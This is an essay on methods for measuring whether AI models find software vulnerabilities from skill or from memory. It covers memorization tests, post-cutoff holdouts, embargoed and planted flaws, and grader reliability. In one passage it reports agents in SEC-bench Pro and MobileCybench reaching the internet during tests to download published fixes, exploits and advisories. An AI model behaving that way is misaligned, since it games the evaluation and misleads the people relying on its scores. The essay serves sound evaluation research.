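In real software, names are more informative. An evaluator could give a model the name of the kernel component that contained Copy Fail and ask which vulnerability it had. A reply that described the 2017 optimization would almost certainly come from memory. A vaguer reply could be a lucky guess. For example, components that read network packets often lack a length check, so a model could guess that flaw from the component's name. The evaluator should therefore ask the same question about components with no known flaws and see how often the model gives similar answers.

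*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) measures how much a model remembers of SWE-bench Verified, the set of old bugs in which CAISI found agents looking up fixes. Human experts split each bug report into pieces, from general to specific. The model starts with the bug's identifier and a few pieces, then receives more in each round, but never sees the code, the fix or the tests. The study sorts the replies by what the model recalled: nothing useful, the affected files or functions, the logic of the repair, or actual lines of the patch or tests. Early replies are the best evidence of memory, since a good programmer may be able to work out the repair from a detailed bug report.

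### Changing the code

An evaluator can also show the model the fixed version of the program. If the model still reports the old flaw, it may be reciting what it learned about the earlier version.

Grading needs care because fixed code can contain other flaws. *From SFT to RL* (2026), a study of training models to detect vulnerabilities, has a suitable rule. Its grader marks an answer on fixed code wrong only if the answer reports a flaw with exactly the same root cause as the fixed one. If the model reports a different flaw, even another out-of-bounds access in the same code, the grader marks the answer "unknown".

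A wrong answer does not have to come from memory, though. *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026), from the security company depthfirst, reports on a test of whether agents notice that known flaws are gone from a newer version of a program. Agents did worse when they were set to think longer, because they talked themselves into believing that some flaw must remain. They had been given a list of the earlier flaws, so they did not need to remember anything. A correct answer does not rule out memory either, since a model that remembers both the flaw and its fix will correctly report that the new version is safe.

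*Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands* (2025) proposes a related way to detect memorization in tests of patching. Such tests often point the model to the vulnerable line, or remove that line and ask the model to fill the gap. A model that has learned the fixed file can then produce the fix without understanding the flaw. The paper suggests pointing to the wrong line instead. A model that works from the information it is given should then rarely produce the right fix, so frequent success suggests memory. This test made sense for models that only completed the code they were given, but an agent with access to the whole program can ignore the hint, read the surrounding code and find the flaw without having memorized the fix.

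A renaming test keeps the flaw but changes details that might trigger a memory of it. The evaluator renames functions and variables and rearranges the code without changing what it does. *Concerned with Data Contamination?* (2024) describes earlier studies that did this by hand or with AI assistants. If the model's success rate drops, it may have relied on recognising the original. But some drop is likely even without memory, because names like "length" also help a model understand code it has never seen. The evaluator can check for this by making the same changes to vulnerabilities from after the model's training cutoff and comparing the drops. If there is no drop, the model may still have recognised the program from its structure.

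Such changes have become more important as scores have risen. In 2025, the best agent that Lee and colleagues tested patched 34.0% of SEC-bench's vulnerabilities. *PatchBench* (2026) reports a pass rate of 97.3%. To estimate how much of that is memory, it compares the models' patches with the developers' own and treats a similarity score above 0.75 as a sign of memorization. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded that threshold on 8.3% of its patches when it saw only the vulnerable code and its immediate context, and on 22.0% when it worked as an agent with access to the whole repository.

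The rise could mean that the model recalls more of the published fix when it sees more context, or that the agent learned the project's habits from the surrounding code and wrote what the developers would have written. Many security fixes are short, and there are few ways to add a missing length check. Comparing a model's patches with the developers' patches for vulnerabilities from after the training cutoff would show how often the model arrives at the same wording independently. *PatchBench* guards against recall by moving vulnerabilities into different code and altering the code around the place that needs the patch, so that the published fix no longer fits.

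### Reading the transcripts

An agent's transcript records the commands it ran, the files it opened and usually some of its reasoning. It can provide the strongest evidence of memory, as it did with CVE-2024-1086. Carlini and colleagues still doubt that memory explains their model's success on known kernel flaws, because its exploits for newly discovered flaws were similarly sophisticated. Their reasoning is an informal version of the before-and-after comparison, and it depends on the known and new flaws being about equally hard to exploit.

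depthfirst used transcripts to screen the examples in dfbench. It ran frontier models on all of them and removed any in which the agent cited a CVE number or identified the vulnerability without reading the file that contained the cause. The second condition is clever because it does not depend on the transcript mentioning prior knowledge. This left 253 examples with 910 vulnerabilities. depthfirst does not report how many examples it removed.

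Both conditions have exceptions. A model can invent a CVE number or attach a real one to the wrong flaw, so an evaluator should check that the number matches. An agent can also see the important lines of a file without opening it, by running a search that prints them. The larger weakness is that a model that remembers where the flaw is can open the right file first, and its transcript will look like that of a lucky or skilful researcher. Evaluators could count how many files an agent reads before it reaches the flawed one, and compare this with the count for vulnerabilities from after the cutoff.

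Searching transcripts for statements that the model has seen the answer before is a weaker test, because a model that remembers an answer won't necessarily write that it does, and some developers release only a summary of its reasoning. Xiong and Zhang searched 15,636 transcripts for phrases such as "memorized" and "I've seen this before" and found no claim of having seen the benchmark.

The evaluator also has to repeat the screening for each new model, because a model with more recent training data may remember examples that earlier models do not.

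### Statistical tests and canary strings

Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest method measures how well the model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in the text, on the theory that a model better predicts text it was trained on. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this is hard with modern models because they are trained on enormous collections, usually only once on each text, so a single text has little effect on the model.

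*The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition that tested such methods on source code. Katzy and colleagues collected files that certain open models had seen in training and files that the models had not seen. They kept only those that a simple word-counting program put in the wrong group, so that contestants could not win by noticing differences in vocabulary.

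The score was the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen training file above a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. The winning method scored 0.773 on the model StarCoder2-3B and 0.753 on Mellum, a model the contestants had no access to. The other methods, which relied on how well the model predicts the text, scored between 0.56 and 0.61. The winning method also examines the model's internal activations, which outsiders cannot do with the leading commercial models.

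A more basic difficulty with vulnerabilities is that the flawed code itself is nearly always in the training data, so the evaluator would have to test whether the model remembers each text that explains the flaw. That is impractical, and the model may have learned the answer from a text the evaluator has never seen.

Evaluators who write their own test files can check for leaks without guesswork by putting a canary, a long random string, in every file. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, the string was in its training data, because it is too long and random to guess.

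A positive result is therefore close to proof of exposure to the string, though the source might be a web page that discusses the canary rather than the test itself. A negative result proves little, since a model may retain a file's meaning but not an arbitrary string in it, and people who copy the files may leave the canary out. Canaries cannot protect tests made from public vulnerabilities, because other people wrote the advisories and articles about them. They are more useful in private targets, where a different string in each could later reveal which target got into a new model's training data.

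### When a test finds nothing

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, point out that a test can find no sign of contamination either because there is none or because the test is too weak. They give a formula for roughly how many tasks a test must examine to have an 80% chance of detecting contamination:

m ≈ (2.486 / (α × e))²

Here α is the share of tasks that the model saw in training, and e is how far seeing a task shifts the test's measurement, in standard deviations. If the model saw 20% of the tasks and seeing a task shifts the measurement by half a standard deviation, the test needs about 620 tasks. If the model saw 5%, the test needs almost 10,000, many more than any benchmark described here contains. If seeing a task doesn't shift the measurement, e is zero and no number of tasks is enough.

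The formula is only a rough guide. Shihab and colleagues checked its recommended sample sizes in nine experiments, and all nine missed the intended detection rate, so they advise simulating the actual test first. They also cite an evaluation of contamination tests on 25 models in which only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct.

When Shihab and colleagues added benchmark questions to a small model's training data, exact copies left the strongest trace and paraphrases a weaker one. Knowledge of a vulnerability spreads largely through paraphrases in advisories, news articles and blog posts. A model could learn the flaw well from these and show little sign of having seen any particular text.

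Failing to detect memory therefore does not prove its absence. An evaluator who reports a negative result should also report how large a leak would have to be for the test to catch it. Carlini and colleagues avoided this problem by using vulnerabilities that nobody had found before, which a model cannot have read about in training. That argument holds only if the evaluator can establish that the flaws were unpublished, which no test of the model's memory can do.

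## Tests built from vulnerabilities disclosed after the training cutoff

When evaluators cannot tell whether a model remembers a vulnerability, they can test it on vulnerabilities disclosed after its training cutoff, which it had no chance to read about. A test set made only of these is called a temporal holdout. It needs no secret code or help from maintainers, because other people have already found, fixed and described the flaws by the time the test runs. The test is blind but not prospective, because the answers are already public and the evaluator relies on dates and a sealed test machine to keep them from the model.

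### The procedure

1. Choose the model. Record its exact version, its stated training cutoff c, and where the developer stated it.
2. Collect vulnerabilities disclosed after c from advisories, bug trackers and the CVE catalogue. Keep those with a public fix and, if possible, a proof of concept.
3. For each one, find t, the earliest date on which any public text described the flaw or its fix. Keep the vulnerability only if t is later than c + m, where m is a safety margin.
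4. Check out the code as it stood just before the first commit of the fix. Run the proof of concept on this version and on the fixed one, to confirm that the flaw is present and that the fix removes it.
5. Copy the files without the project's history. Search them for anything that refers to the flaw, such as an issue number in a comment, and search the test machine for newer copies of the same software.
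6. Run the model without internet access, with the same prompt and budget for every target.
7. Grade the findings, read the transcripts for signs of leakage, and publish the dates along with the scores.

Step 4 removes many candidates. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started with 450 security reports about V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and got 103 usable tasks from them. The other reports lacked a proof of concept or a linked fix, did not run in the engine alone, or did not reproduce reliably. The full benchmark has 344 tasks from V8, Firefox's engine SpiderMonkey and the Linux kernel.

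The same benchmark shows why step 6 has to cover more than the test machine's own connection. The Codex agent could reach the internet through shell commands and through a search tool that its provider runs. In early runs with both available, it opened the commit that fixed one kernel flaw, downloaded the patch for another, and downloaded the original program that triggers a third. With GPT-5.5, it solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks in these early runs and 106 in the final offline runs. Lee and colleagues also tightened the grading in between, so the difference does not measure how much the internet helped.

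Blocking network access stops agents from looking up outside information. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 13 Android applications. In some runs, the agent had only the compiled app and a restricted network. In 15 of the 61 successful runs of this kind, the agent tried to look up the app's public source code, and a proxy blocked every attempt. In the runs with source code, the network was open, and in four successful ones the agent fetched a published advisory.

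Evaluators can also spoil a holdout by adjusting the prompt or the agent's tools until the score on the new vulnerabilities improves, because this fits the system to the test. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) avoids this in a study of hand-written detection rules. It splits 446 security advisories at 1 April 2026 and uses the 229 older ones to write the rules. The researchers collected the 217 newer ones only after committing all the rules, and tested the rules on them once.

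### Which date has to come after the cutoff

A vulnerability has several dates, and most catalogues make the least suitable ones the easiest to sort by.

| Date | Problem with filtering on it alone |
| --- | --- |
| First private report | Often unpublished; also rules out flaws that were still secret at the cutoff |
| First public mention | The right date, but finding it takes a search that can miss something |
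| Fix commit | A bug-tracker entry may have described the flaw earlier |
| CVE reservation | Can fall before or after the flaw became public |
| Advisory or CVE publication | The fix may have been public for weeks |

Filtering by CVE date fails when a flaw was quietly fixed earlier, as it would have with Copy Fail. The year in a CVE number is no more reliable. *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write rules for code-analysis tools, instead dates its 300 tasks by when the CVE record was published. Zhang and colleagues mostly use the same date for MobileCybench, but warn that a vendor's advisory may have revealed a flaw earlier.

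Bug trackers are harder to deal with than quiet fixes, because a user may post a crash, with the file that causes it, long before anyone recognises it as a security problem. An automatic service called syzbot routinely posts crashes it finds in the Linux kernel, along with programs that trigger them. Training on such an entry would expose a model to the component, the type of error and a working proof of concept, even though the bug was not labelled a vulnerability. The evaluator therefore has to search the tracker for the function names and error messages, since a search for the CVE number will find only what people wrote after the number was assigned.

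The date of the fix is a reasonable compromise when a full search for the earliest public mention of a flaw takes too much work. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a study of Linux kernel flaws, divides its cases by the date a developer submitted the patch. This accounts for fixes published quietly before the flaw was disclosed, but not for bug reports that came before the patch.

For most flaws, it doesn't matter whether the private report came before the cutoff, because private reports are not normally in training data. Flaws that researchers found with a commercial model are an exception, because the model's developer may have had the finding on its servers weeks before the maintainers published anything. An evaluator who tests a later model from that developer should require that the private report also came after the cutoff, or get the developer's assurance that it did not train on such data.

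A flaw disclosed after the training cutoff may also be an old one that survives in copied code, and someone may have described the original years earlier.

### How far to trust a stated cutoff

For the models they tested, Zhang and colleagues list training cutoffs of December 2025 for GPT-5.5, January 2026 for Opus 4.8, February 2026 for GPT-5.6-Sol and May 2026 for Opus 5. GLM-5.2's developer doesn't publish a cutoff, so Zhang and colleagues used the date of their own runs, July 2026, as the latest possible one. This assumption is safe, but under it, any flaw already public by then might have been in the model's training data.

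Most of these statements name only a month. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) sensibly puts CVEs from that month in neither the pre-cutoff nor the post-cutoff group. If the developer gives a day, the paper counts CVEs published on that day as before the cutoff.

These rules do not help if the stated cutoff covers only pretraining and later training stages used newer material. Leaving a margin of a month or two after the stated cutoff reduces the risk, but nobody outside the company can say how long it needs to be.

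A stricter rule is to accept only flaws that became public after the model's release. A model cannot have trained on text written after it was finished, whichever stage of training the developer's stated cutoff refers to. The rule works best for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, because the evaluator can keep a copy and show that it has not changed. It is weaker for models behind a developer's interface because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the developer can change the model without changing its name. The rule also makes the test set smaller, since it excludes all flaws disclosed between the cutoff and the release.

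### Why the set expires

Copy Fail's fix became public on 1 April 2026. By the stated cutoffs, Copy Fail could serve in a holdout for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-Sol, but not for Opus 5. Every new model moves the line in this way, and the number of vulnerabilities left for it is roughly

n = r × (T − c − m)

where T is the date of the test and r is the number of usable vulnerabilities that appear each month. Suppose that r is 47, the test takes place at the end of July 2026 and the margin is one month. GPT-5.6-Sol then has about 188 usable vulnerabilities and Opus 5 has 47. The newest models, which people most want to test, always have the fewest.

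*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) was by far the largest benchmark of this kind when it was built, with 1,507 memory errors in 188 open-source projects. An agent receives the code and a short description of the flaw and must produce an input that triggers it. Most of the cases come from an existing collection that ends in July 2024. Wang and colleagues added 139 newer ones, partly to compare results before and after the models' cutoffs. *Patch-to-PoC* makes the same comparison, with a cutoff of 30 September 2024, for two configurations of a system that works from the kernel's patches.

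| Test | Model or configuration | Solved, before cutoff | Solved, after cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) |
| CyberGym | GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) |
| CyberGym | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) |
| CyberGym | o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) |
| Patch-to-PoC | Medium | 48.3% of 58 | 45.2% of 42 |
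| Patch-to-PoC | XHigh | 58.6% of 58 | 52.4% of 42 |

None of CyberGym's differences is statistically significant, but with 142 newer cases the comparison could reliably detect only drops of about 7 points or more. For GPT-4.1, a 7-point drop would mean losing most of its score. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a review, notes that scores can also rise after the cutoff, presumably because the newer records differ in other ways.

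Both tests also give the model substantial help. The patches in *Patch-to-PoC* identify the flaw, so the cutoff hides only the published exploits and write-ups from the model. CyberGym's hardest setting is closer to discovery, because the agent gets the code with no description and has to trigger the particular flaw in the answer key. An agent using GPT-4.1 did this for 5 of the 142 flaws disclosed after the cutoff, or 3.5%, the same as its rate on the whole benchmark. With only five successes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 8%, but this is some of the more direct evidence that by 2025 a model could find flaws it had not read about.

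CyberGym's newest vulnerability dates from April 2025, before every cutoff that Zhang and colleagues list. Several developers have reported CyberGym scores in the system cards for new models. The benchmark can still measure whether a new model can reproduce a flaw from its description, but no part of it is a holdout for 2026 models.

Other benchmarks have the same problem to different degrees. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* counts 16 combinations of agent, model and task that fall after a cutoff, but they involve only three CVEs. The paper warns against calculating a combined success rate, because it would count those three flaws repeatedly. *JavaVulBench* (2026) divides its test set into "risky" and "clean" vulnerabilities separately for each model, and asks users to report the clean score next to the overall score. This at least makes it obvious when few clean vulnerabilities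 remain.

The number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, according to *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026). If SEC-bench Pro's yield from V8 is typical, most of these will not make usable tests. Lee and colleagues designed their pipeline to turn new reports into tasks with little manual work, using coding agents to rebuild the old versions of the software. The pipeline also accepts old reports, including Mozilla advisories from as early as 2018, so an evaluator who wants a holdout still has to filter its output by date.

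### N-Day-Bench and its judge

N-Day-Bench (2026) collects new cases every month to deal with expiry. It uses three AI agents. The curator turns a disclosed vulnerability into a test case with an answer key. The finder, which runs the model under test, has 24 shell steps to explore the code before reporting its findings. The judge compares the report with the answer key.

N-Day-Bench's limit of 24 steps is low. Agents in MobileCybench typically made 142 tool calls in a run, and Codex with GPT-5.5 averaged 200 on SEC-bench Pro's V8 tasks. N-Day-Bench therefore tests whether a model can quickly pick the right place to look, since one that starts in the wrong place has little chance to recover. The low limit also makes leakage more helpful, because a model that remembers which file had the flaw can skip the search, which takes most of the steps. The monthly refresh therefore matters more than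 it would with a higher limit.

According to AI Beat (2026), the April 2026 run had 47 cases. GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same, GPT-5.4 was about 4 points away from them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.5, some 15 points behind the rest. If every case counts equally, 4 points is about two cases, so the April run cannot rank the top three models. AI Beat expects the monthly runs to smooth out such differences over time. They will, as long as the pooled score for each comparison excludes months before the newest model's training cutoff.

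The judge is the weaker part of the design. In one reported case, the judge graded a run a success even though the finder never found the file containing the flaw. The finder may have guessed a plausible flaw from the surrounding code and described it well enough to satisfy a judge that only reads text. Or the answer may have been in the model's training data, which is why depthfirst removed examples in which an agent named a flaw without reading the file. A lenient judge is the more likely explanation because the cases are so recent. Either way, the run shouldn't count, and a simple program could have caught it by checking whether the transcript contains the flawed lines.

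A judge does better when it has results from running the code. SEC-bench Pro's grader runs each proof of concept on three builds of the software: the flawed version, the fixed version, and the latest version. A language model then reads the output and decides whether the crash came from the intended flaw. Lee and colleagues checked its decisions by hand and found that the model credited 455 runs, 451 of them correctly, and missed 13 valid ones.

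They also tried the simpler rule that CyberGym and others use, which accepts a proof of concept only if it crashes the flawed version and runs cleanly on the fixed one. This rule rejected 204 of the 464 valid solutions. In one of them, CVE-2023-31248, the input triggered the right error in the old kernel, but the fixed build still crashed because of a related bug. The third build also helps when an agent finds a flaw outside the answer key, since a crash in the latest version may come from a flaw nobody has fixed. Lee and colleagues found two unknown V8 vulnerabilities this way, one of which earned a $20,000 bounty.

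### The newest answers are the least checked

A holdout test uses flaws that have been public for only weeks or months. This keeps the model from answering from memory, but other researchers have had little time to find mistakes in the answer key.

EVMbench, which OpenAI released with the investment firm Paradigm in February 2026, tests whether agents can find, fix and exploit flaws in smart contracts, blockchain programs that often control money. It contains 120 vulnerabilities from 40 audits, and the agents have no web access during the test. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed the benchmark and found that most of these audits were public contests from 2024 and 2025. OpenZeppelin lists training cutoffs of May 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and August 2025 for GPT-5.2, so these models had probably been trained on many of the audit reports. EVMbench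 includes a canary string, a marker that helps developers keep the benchmark out of training data, but the original reports had been on the web without it for months.

OpenZeppelin then examined the EVMbench audits from after August 2025, which the models were least likely to remember. It concluded that four vulnerabilities the benchmark rates as high severity are not exploitable.

Two of the four depend on arithmetic that Solidity, the contracts' programming language, no longer allows. In older versions, subtracting too much from a balance made it wrap around to an enormous number. Since version 0.8, the transaction fails and all its changes are undone. One claimed attack assumes the old behaviour. In the other, an attacker calls the same withdrawal function repeatedly before the first call has finished. According to OpenZeppelin, each call still reduces the attacker's balance, so trying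 to withdraw more than the attacker owns makes the whole sequence fail.

The third claim is that someone could reuse a signed payment voucher on a different network, but the signature covers the network's identity. The fourth is that a user could cancel an order twice and get two refunds, but the first cancellation erases the owner's address and the second then fails a check.

OpenZeppelin has an interest in the matter, since it sells audits and is developing its own AI security tools. But its arguments are specific enough for another expert to check against the code, and running the claimed attacks should settle most of them. OpenZeppelin reviewed only a subset of the benchmark, so its review doesn't show whether the older audits contain fewer errors. They probably do, because people have had more time to dispute them, and a developer who disagrees with a finding usually says so within the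 first few months.

Errors of this kind do more damage than noise because a model loses a point for correctly reporting no flaw and gains one for reporting the supposed flaw just because the code looks suspicious. In a small holdout, a handful of bad entries can change the models' ranking. OpenZeppelin recommends that every entry have a proof of concept that anyone can reproduce, and that experts review the set before publication. Step 4 of the procedure covers the first recommendation for flaws that a program can trigger. For other flaws, the evaluator should have two people check the newest entries independently and should rescore old results whenever an entry turns out to be wrong.

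Correct entries can also measure something other than discovery. Zhang and colleagues used an old version of ownCloud, a file-sharing program, because it still had the flaws they wanted. GPT-5.6-Sol produced a working attack that matched CVE-2023-49105, which had been public for more than two years before the model's cutoff. They count this as building an exploit and don't claim that the model discovered anything.

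### Running an older model on a famous flaw

An easy way to test a model on a flaw disclosed well after its training cutoff is to give an older model one that a newer model has just found. If the older model finds the flaw, it cannot have learned about it from the announcement. Several people did this in 2026, after Anthropic publicised the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, to argue that ordinary models could find them too.

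The best-known target was a 1998 flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw affects the code that handles selective acknowledgements in TCP, the protocol that delivers most internet traffic. Niels Provos, who added that code, describes his attempt on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry. An agent he built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the bug by reading the code but could not trigger it. Provos then switched to Opus 4.6 and, with some manual steering, had it test the affected function by itself with a rapid series of inputs. This revealed what triggered the bug, and the model then crashed a complete OpenBSD system in a virtual machine.

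By OpenZeppelin's dates, both models' training data ended almost a year before Anthropic's announcement, so memory is an unlikely explanation. But Provos knew that OpenBSD had a flaw, which part of it to examine and when the model was on the wrong track. The result is therefore good evidence that these models could recognise and demonstrate the flaw with an expert's help, but weak evidence that they would have found it in an unguided search. His later runs on other software are more direct evidence about discovery, because they found previously unreported flaws without manual steering. However, he still had to help confirm one of those flaws, and he has not yet named the projects.

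The security company AISLE ran a similar test in April 2026. It isolated the code containing several of the publicised flaws and gave it to small open-weight models, which reproduced much of the published analysis. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 95 public CVEs that AISLE's tool had found. It gave ten inexpensive models the full repositories but used the answer key to tell them which one to seven files to examine. The best model found 65 of the 95 in four attempts. Eleven flaws went undetected by every model in the runs with extra background on the code, and nine of those were in C programs.

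Simecek and colleagues acknowledge that the named files are a substantial hint about the vulnerability's location, and that they cannot exclude contamination because the CVEs are public. The named files contain a median of 911 lines. CyberGym's median project has 387,491 lines, so naming the files in a project of that size would rule out 99.8% of the code.

The hint also hides how much work false alarms would create. Without the extra background, the models reported an average of about 1.75 distinct findings per task, including the correct ones. At that rate, a model searching a whole project of CyberGym's median size would produce around 750 reports, and someone would have to find the real flaw among them. The true number would probably be lower, because most files have no serious flaw, but every HoF-Bench task contains a real vulnerability, so the benchmark cannot show how much lower.

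A rerun can avoid most of these problems if the person who operates the model does not know the answer. A colleague who knows it can prepare several components of similar size, one with the publicised flaw and the others with no known flaws. The operator then uses the same prompt, budget and amount of steering for each component, and submits all the findings before learning which one has the publicised flaw.

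## Targets whose answers have never been published

A temporal holdout uses public answers, so it depends on publication dates and on the developer's statement about its training data. Testing a model on a flaw that nobody has described publicly requires neither. Evaluators can also reuse the flaw to test later models for as long as it stays secret. They can get an unpublished answer key in four ways.

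| Source | Where the key comes from | Supply | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embargoed flaws | A finder or maintainer shares a real flaw before disclosure | Small and unpredictable | Secret for days or weeks, and a leak harms users |
| Planted flaws | Someone writes a flaw into existing software | As many as the evaluator can pay for | May not resemble natural flaws |
| Ported flaws | Someone rebuilds a published flaw in different software | Limited to flaws that fit the new program | The model may know the original |
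| Private code | A company uses flaws it has already fixed in its own software | Depends on companies' goodwill | Outsiders cannot check the result |

### Real flaws under embargo

Embargoed flaws are the closest match to CASP's unreleased structures. The finder and the maintainers always know about them, and others often do too. At commercial vendors, security teams receive the reports. Bounty platforms pass researchers' reports to companies and handle the rewards. Coordination centres, such as the CERT Coordination Center in Pittsburgh, get involved when one flaw affects several vendors. A large bounty platform probably has the widest choice of flaws, but it would need its customers' permission to use them.

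The test has to take place after somebody confirms the flaw and before anything about it is published. An embargo can last from a week, the Linux kernel's usual limit, to 90 days, but the fix may become public before the embargo ends.

This happened with Dirty Frag, the kernel flaw whose embargo broke five days early in May 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), the researcher Hyunwoo Kim privately reported its two component flaws on 29 and 30 April, and patches went to a public mailing list. One fix has a commit date of 5 May. Linux distributions got the details only on 7 May. The forum post *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early*, by f33dm3bits, quotes Kim's timeline, which gives the distributions five days and allows Kim to publish at once if a third party does so first.

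A third party, SiCk, released an exploit that same day, 7 May. *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (SiCk, 2026) describes how SiCk built it, one of several then in circulation, from the public fix without any contact with people inside the embargo. Brad Spengler, a kernel security specialist, had already said publicly that the commit fixed a flaw like Copy Fail, and SiCk read the commit and saw how to use the flaw to take over a machine. Kim then published the full details at the maintainers' request (The Record, *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug*), although one of the two flaws still had no fix.

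Anybody could read the fix before the embargo with the distributions began, so a test scheduled for the week of the embargo would have used a flaw that was no longer secret. A 72-hour test that started on 30 April might have finished in time, depending on when the patches reached the mailing list. James (2026), in *Re: Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, a reply to SiCk, remarked on how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits. A week later, Schaumann (2026), in *Re: Linux kernel LPE*, wrote that embargoes are rapidly losing their usefulness.

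If an embargo breaks during a test, the evaluator should stop and keep only the findings sealed before the first public text. The evaluator may also be suspected of the leak. SiCk wrote to the list because people were wondering whether someone inside the embargo had leaked the flaw, and an outside tester with a copy of the report would have been an obvious suspect.

#### Heelan's test of o3

A finder can avoid most of these difficulties by testing a model on a new flaw in the hours before reporting it. The security researcher Sean Heelan did something close to this in 2025, as he describes in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*. He had been auditing ksmbd, a file-sharing server inside the Linux kernel, and had found a flaw, CVE-2025-37778, by hand. The login code released the memory holding a user's details while other code could still use it. When OpenAI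 released o3, he tested it on this flaw.

Heelan gave o3 the code that handles login requests and the functions it calls, up to three levels deep. He chose that depth because it included everything needed to understand the flaw. The prompt described ksmbd, told the model to look for places where the code uses memory after releasing it, and asked it to report nothing rather than a false alarm. The model had no tools. Heelan ran this test 100 times, then another 100 times with the code for all of the server's commands.

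| Model | Code shown | Runs that found the known flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | About 3,300 lines | 8 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About 3,300 lines | 3 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | About 3,300 lines | 0 of 100 |
| o3 | About 12,000 lines | 1 of 100 |

For the first set of 100 o3 runs, Heelan reports 8 that found the bug, 66 that found no bug and 28 false alarms, which add up to 102. The drop from 8 to 1 is probably real (p ≈ 0.035), but the difference between o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.2). For a 90% chance of finding the flaw at least once, an evaluator would need 28 runs at a success rate of 8% per run, or about 230 at 1%.

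Heelan does not say whether the fix for the login flaw was already public when he ran the test. If it was, this was an ordinary holdout test, and its validity depends on o3's training cutoff. The model had no tools, so it could not have looked up the fix.

One report from the larger runs also described a similar flaw in the logoff code that Heelan had not known about, and it became CVE-2025-37899. Memory is a much less likely explanation for this finding. Finding the report took some work, since he estimates that there were about 50 bad reports for every good one.

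The new report also revealed a mistake in Heelan's answer key. His proposed fix for the login flaw was to clear the pointer to the user's details after releasing them. The logoff code already did that and was still vulnerable, because two connections can share a session and one can use the memory just before the other clears the pointer. Some of o3's earlier reports on the login flaw had included this point. A grader who compared them with Heelan's fix might have marked the better answers wrong. Few people have read an unpublished key, so a second expert should check it before the test.

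### Flaws planted on purpose

An evaluator who plants flaws can choose their number, type and timing, and a leak endangers nobody as long as the altered software is used only in the test. The largest experiment with planted flaws so far was the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help.

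*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the contest's final, in which seven systems ran for about 143 hours. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand so that the models could not have learned the answers in training, though they took inspiration from old published flaws. They also included a few real unpublished flaws, some of which they had come across while preparing the contest. For each target, they supplied harnesses, small programs that feed an input to one part of the software. A system had to produce an input that made a harness fail reproducibly.

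| Round | Planted flaws found | Planted flaws patched | Real flaws found, as first announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semifinal, August 2024 | 22 of 59 (37%) | 15 (25%) | 1 |
| Final, August 2025 | 54 of 63 (86%) | 43 (68%) | 18 |

The real flaw found in the semifinal was in the database program SQLite3, according to DARPA (2024). Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* uses the total first reported for the final, 70 planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) corrects that total to 63, which raises the discovery rate from 77% to 86%.

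The number of real flaws is less certain. Zhang, Park and colleagues count 25. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports 27, all of which engineers could reproduce. However, some of these did not count as security problems under the projects' rules, and Google's automatic testing service OSS-Fuzz had already found one. Several projects had also fixed their bugs before the organisers reported them. Woeste thinks this was because the teams had given their harnesses to the projects, and the harnesses found the same bugs again. An unpublished flaw can therefore become known without being leaked.

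The two rounds used different flaws, so the rise from 37% to 86% does not measure how much the systems improved in a year. Many of the flaws in the final were also easy to find. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, a program that tries huge numbers of altered inputs, and it found 34 of the 63 without any AI. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The organisers had deliberately made many of the C flaws easy to find so that they could test patching. The 22 flaws that the competing systems found and the fuzzer missed are better evidence of what the language models contributed. For 15 of the 22, though, the systems had received a list of recent code changes and the information that the flaw was in them.

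#### How planting shows

*AIxCC curl details* (2025), by the maintainer of the download tool curl, describes the flaws that the organisers planted in curl. For one, they added support for an invented protocol called "totallyfineprotocl", with a crude error in the code, a write through a null pointer. Two more planted flaws followed nearly the same pattern in other invented protocols. The maintainer considered all the curl flaws fairly straightforward and suspected that many tools could now find them.

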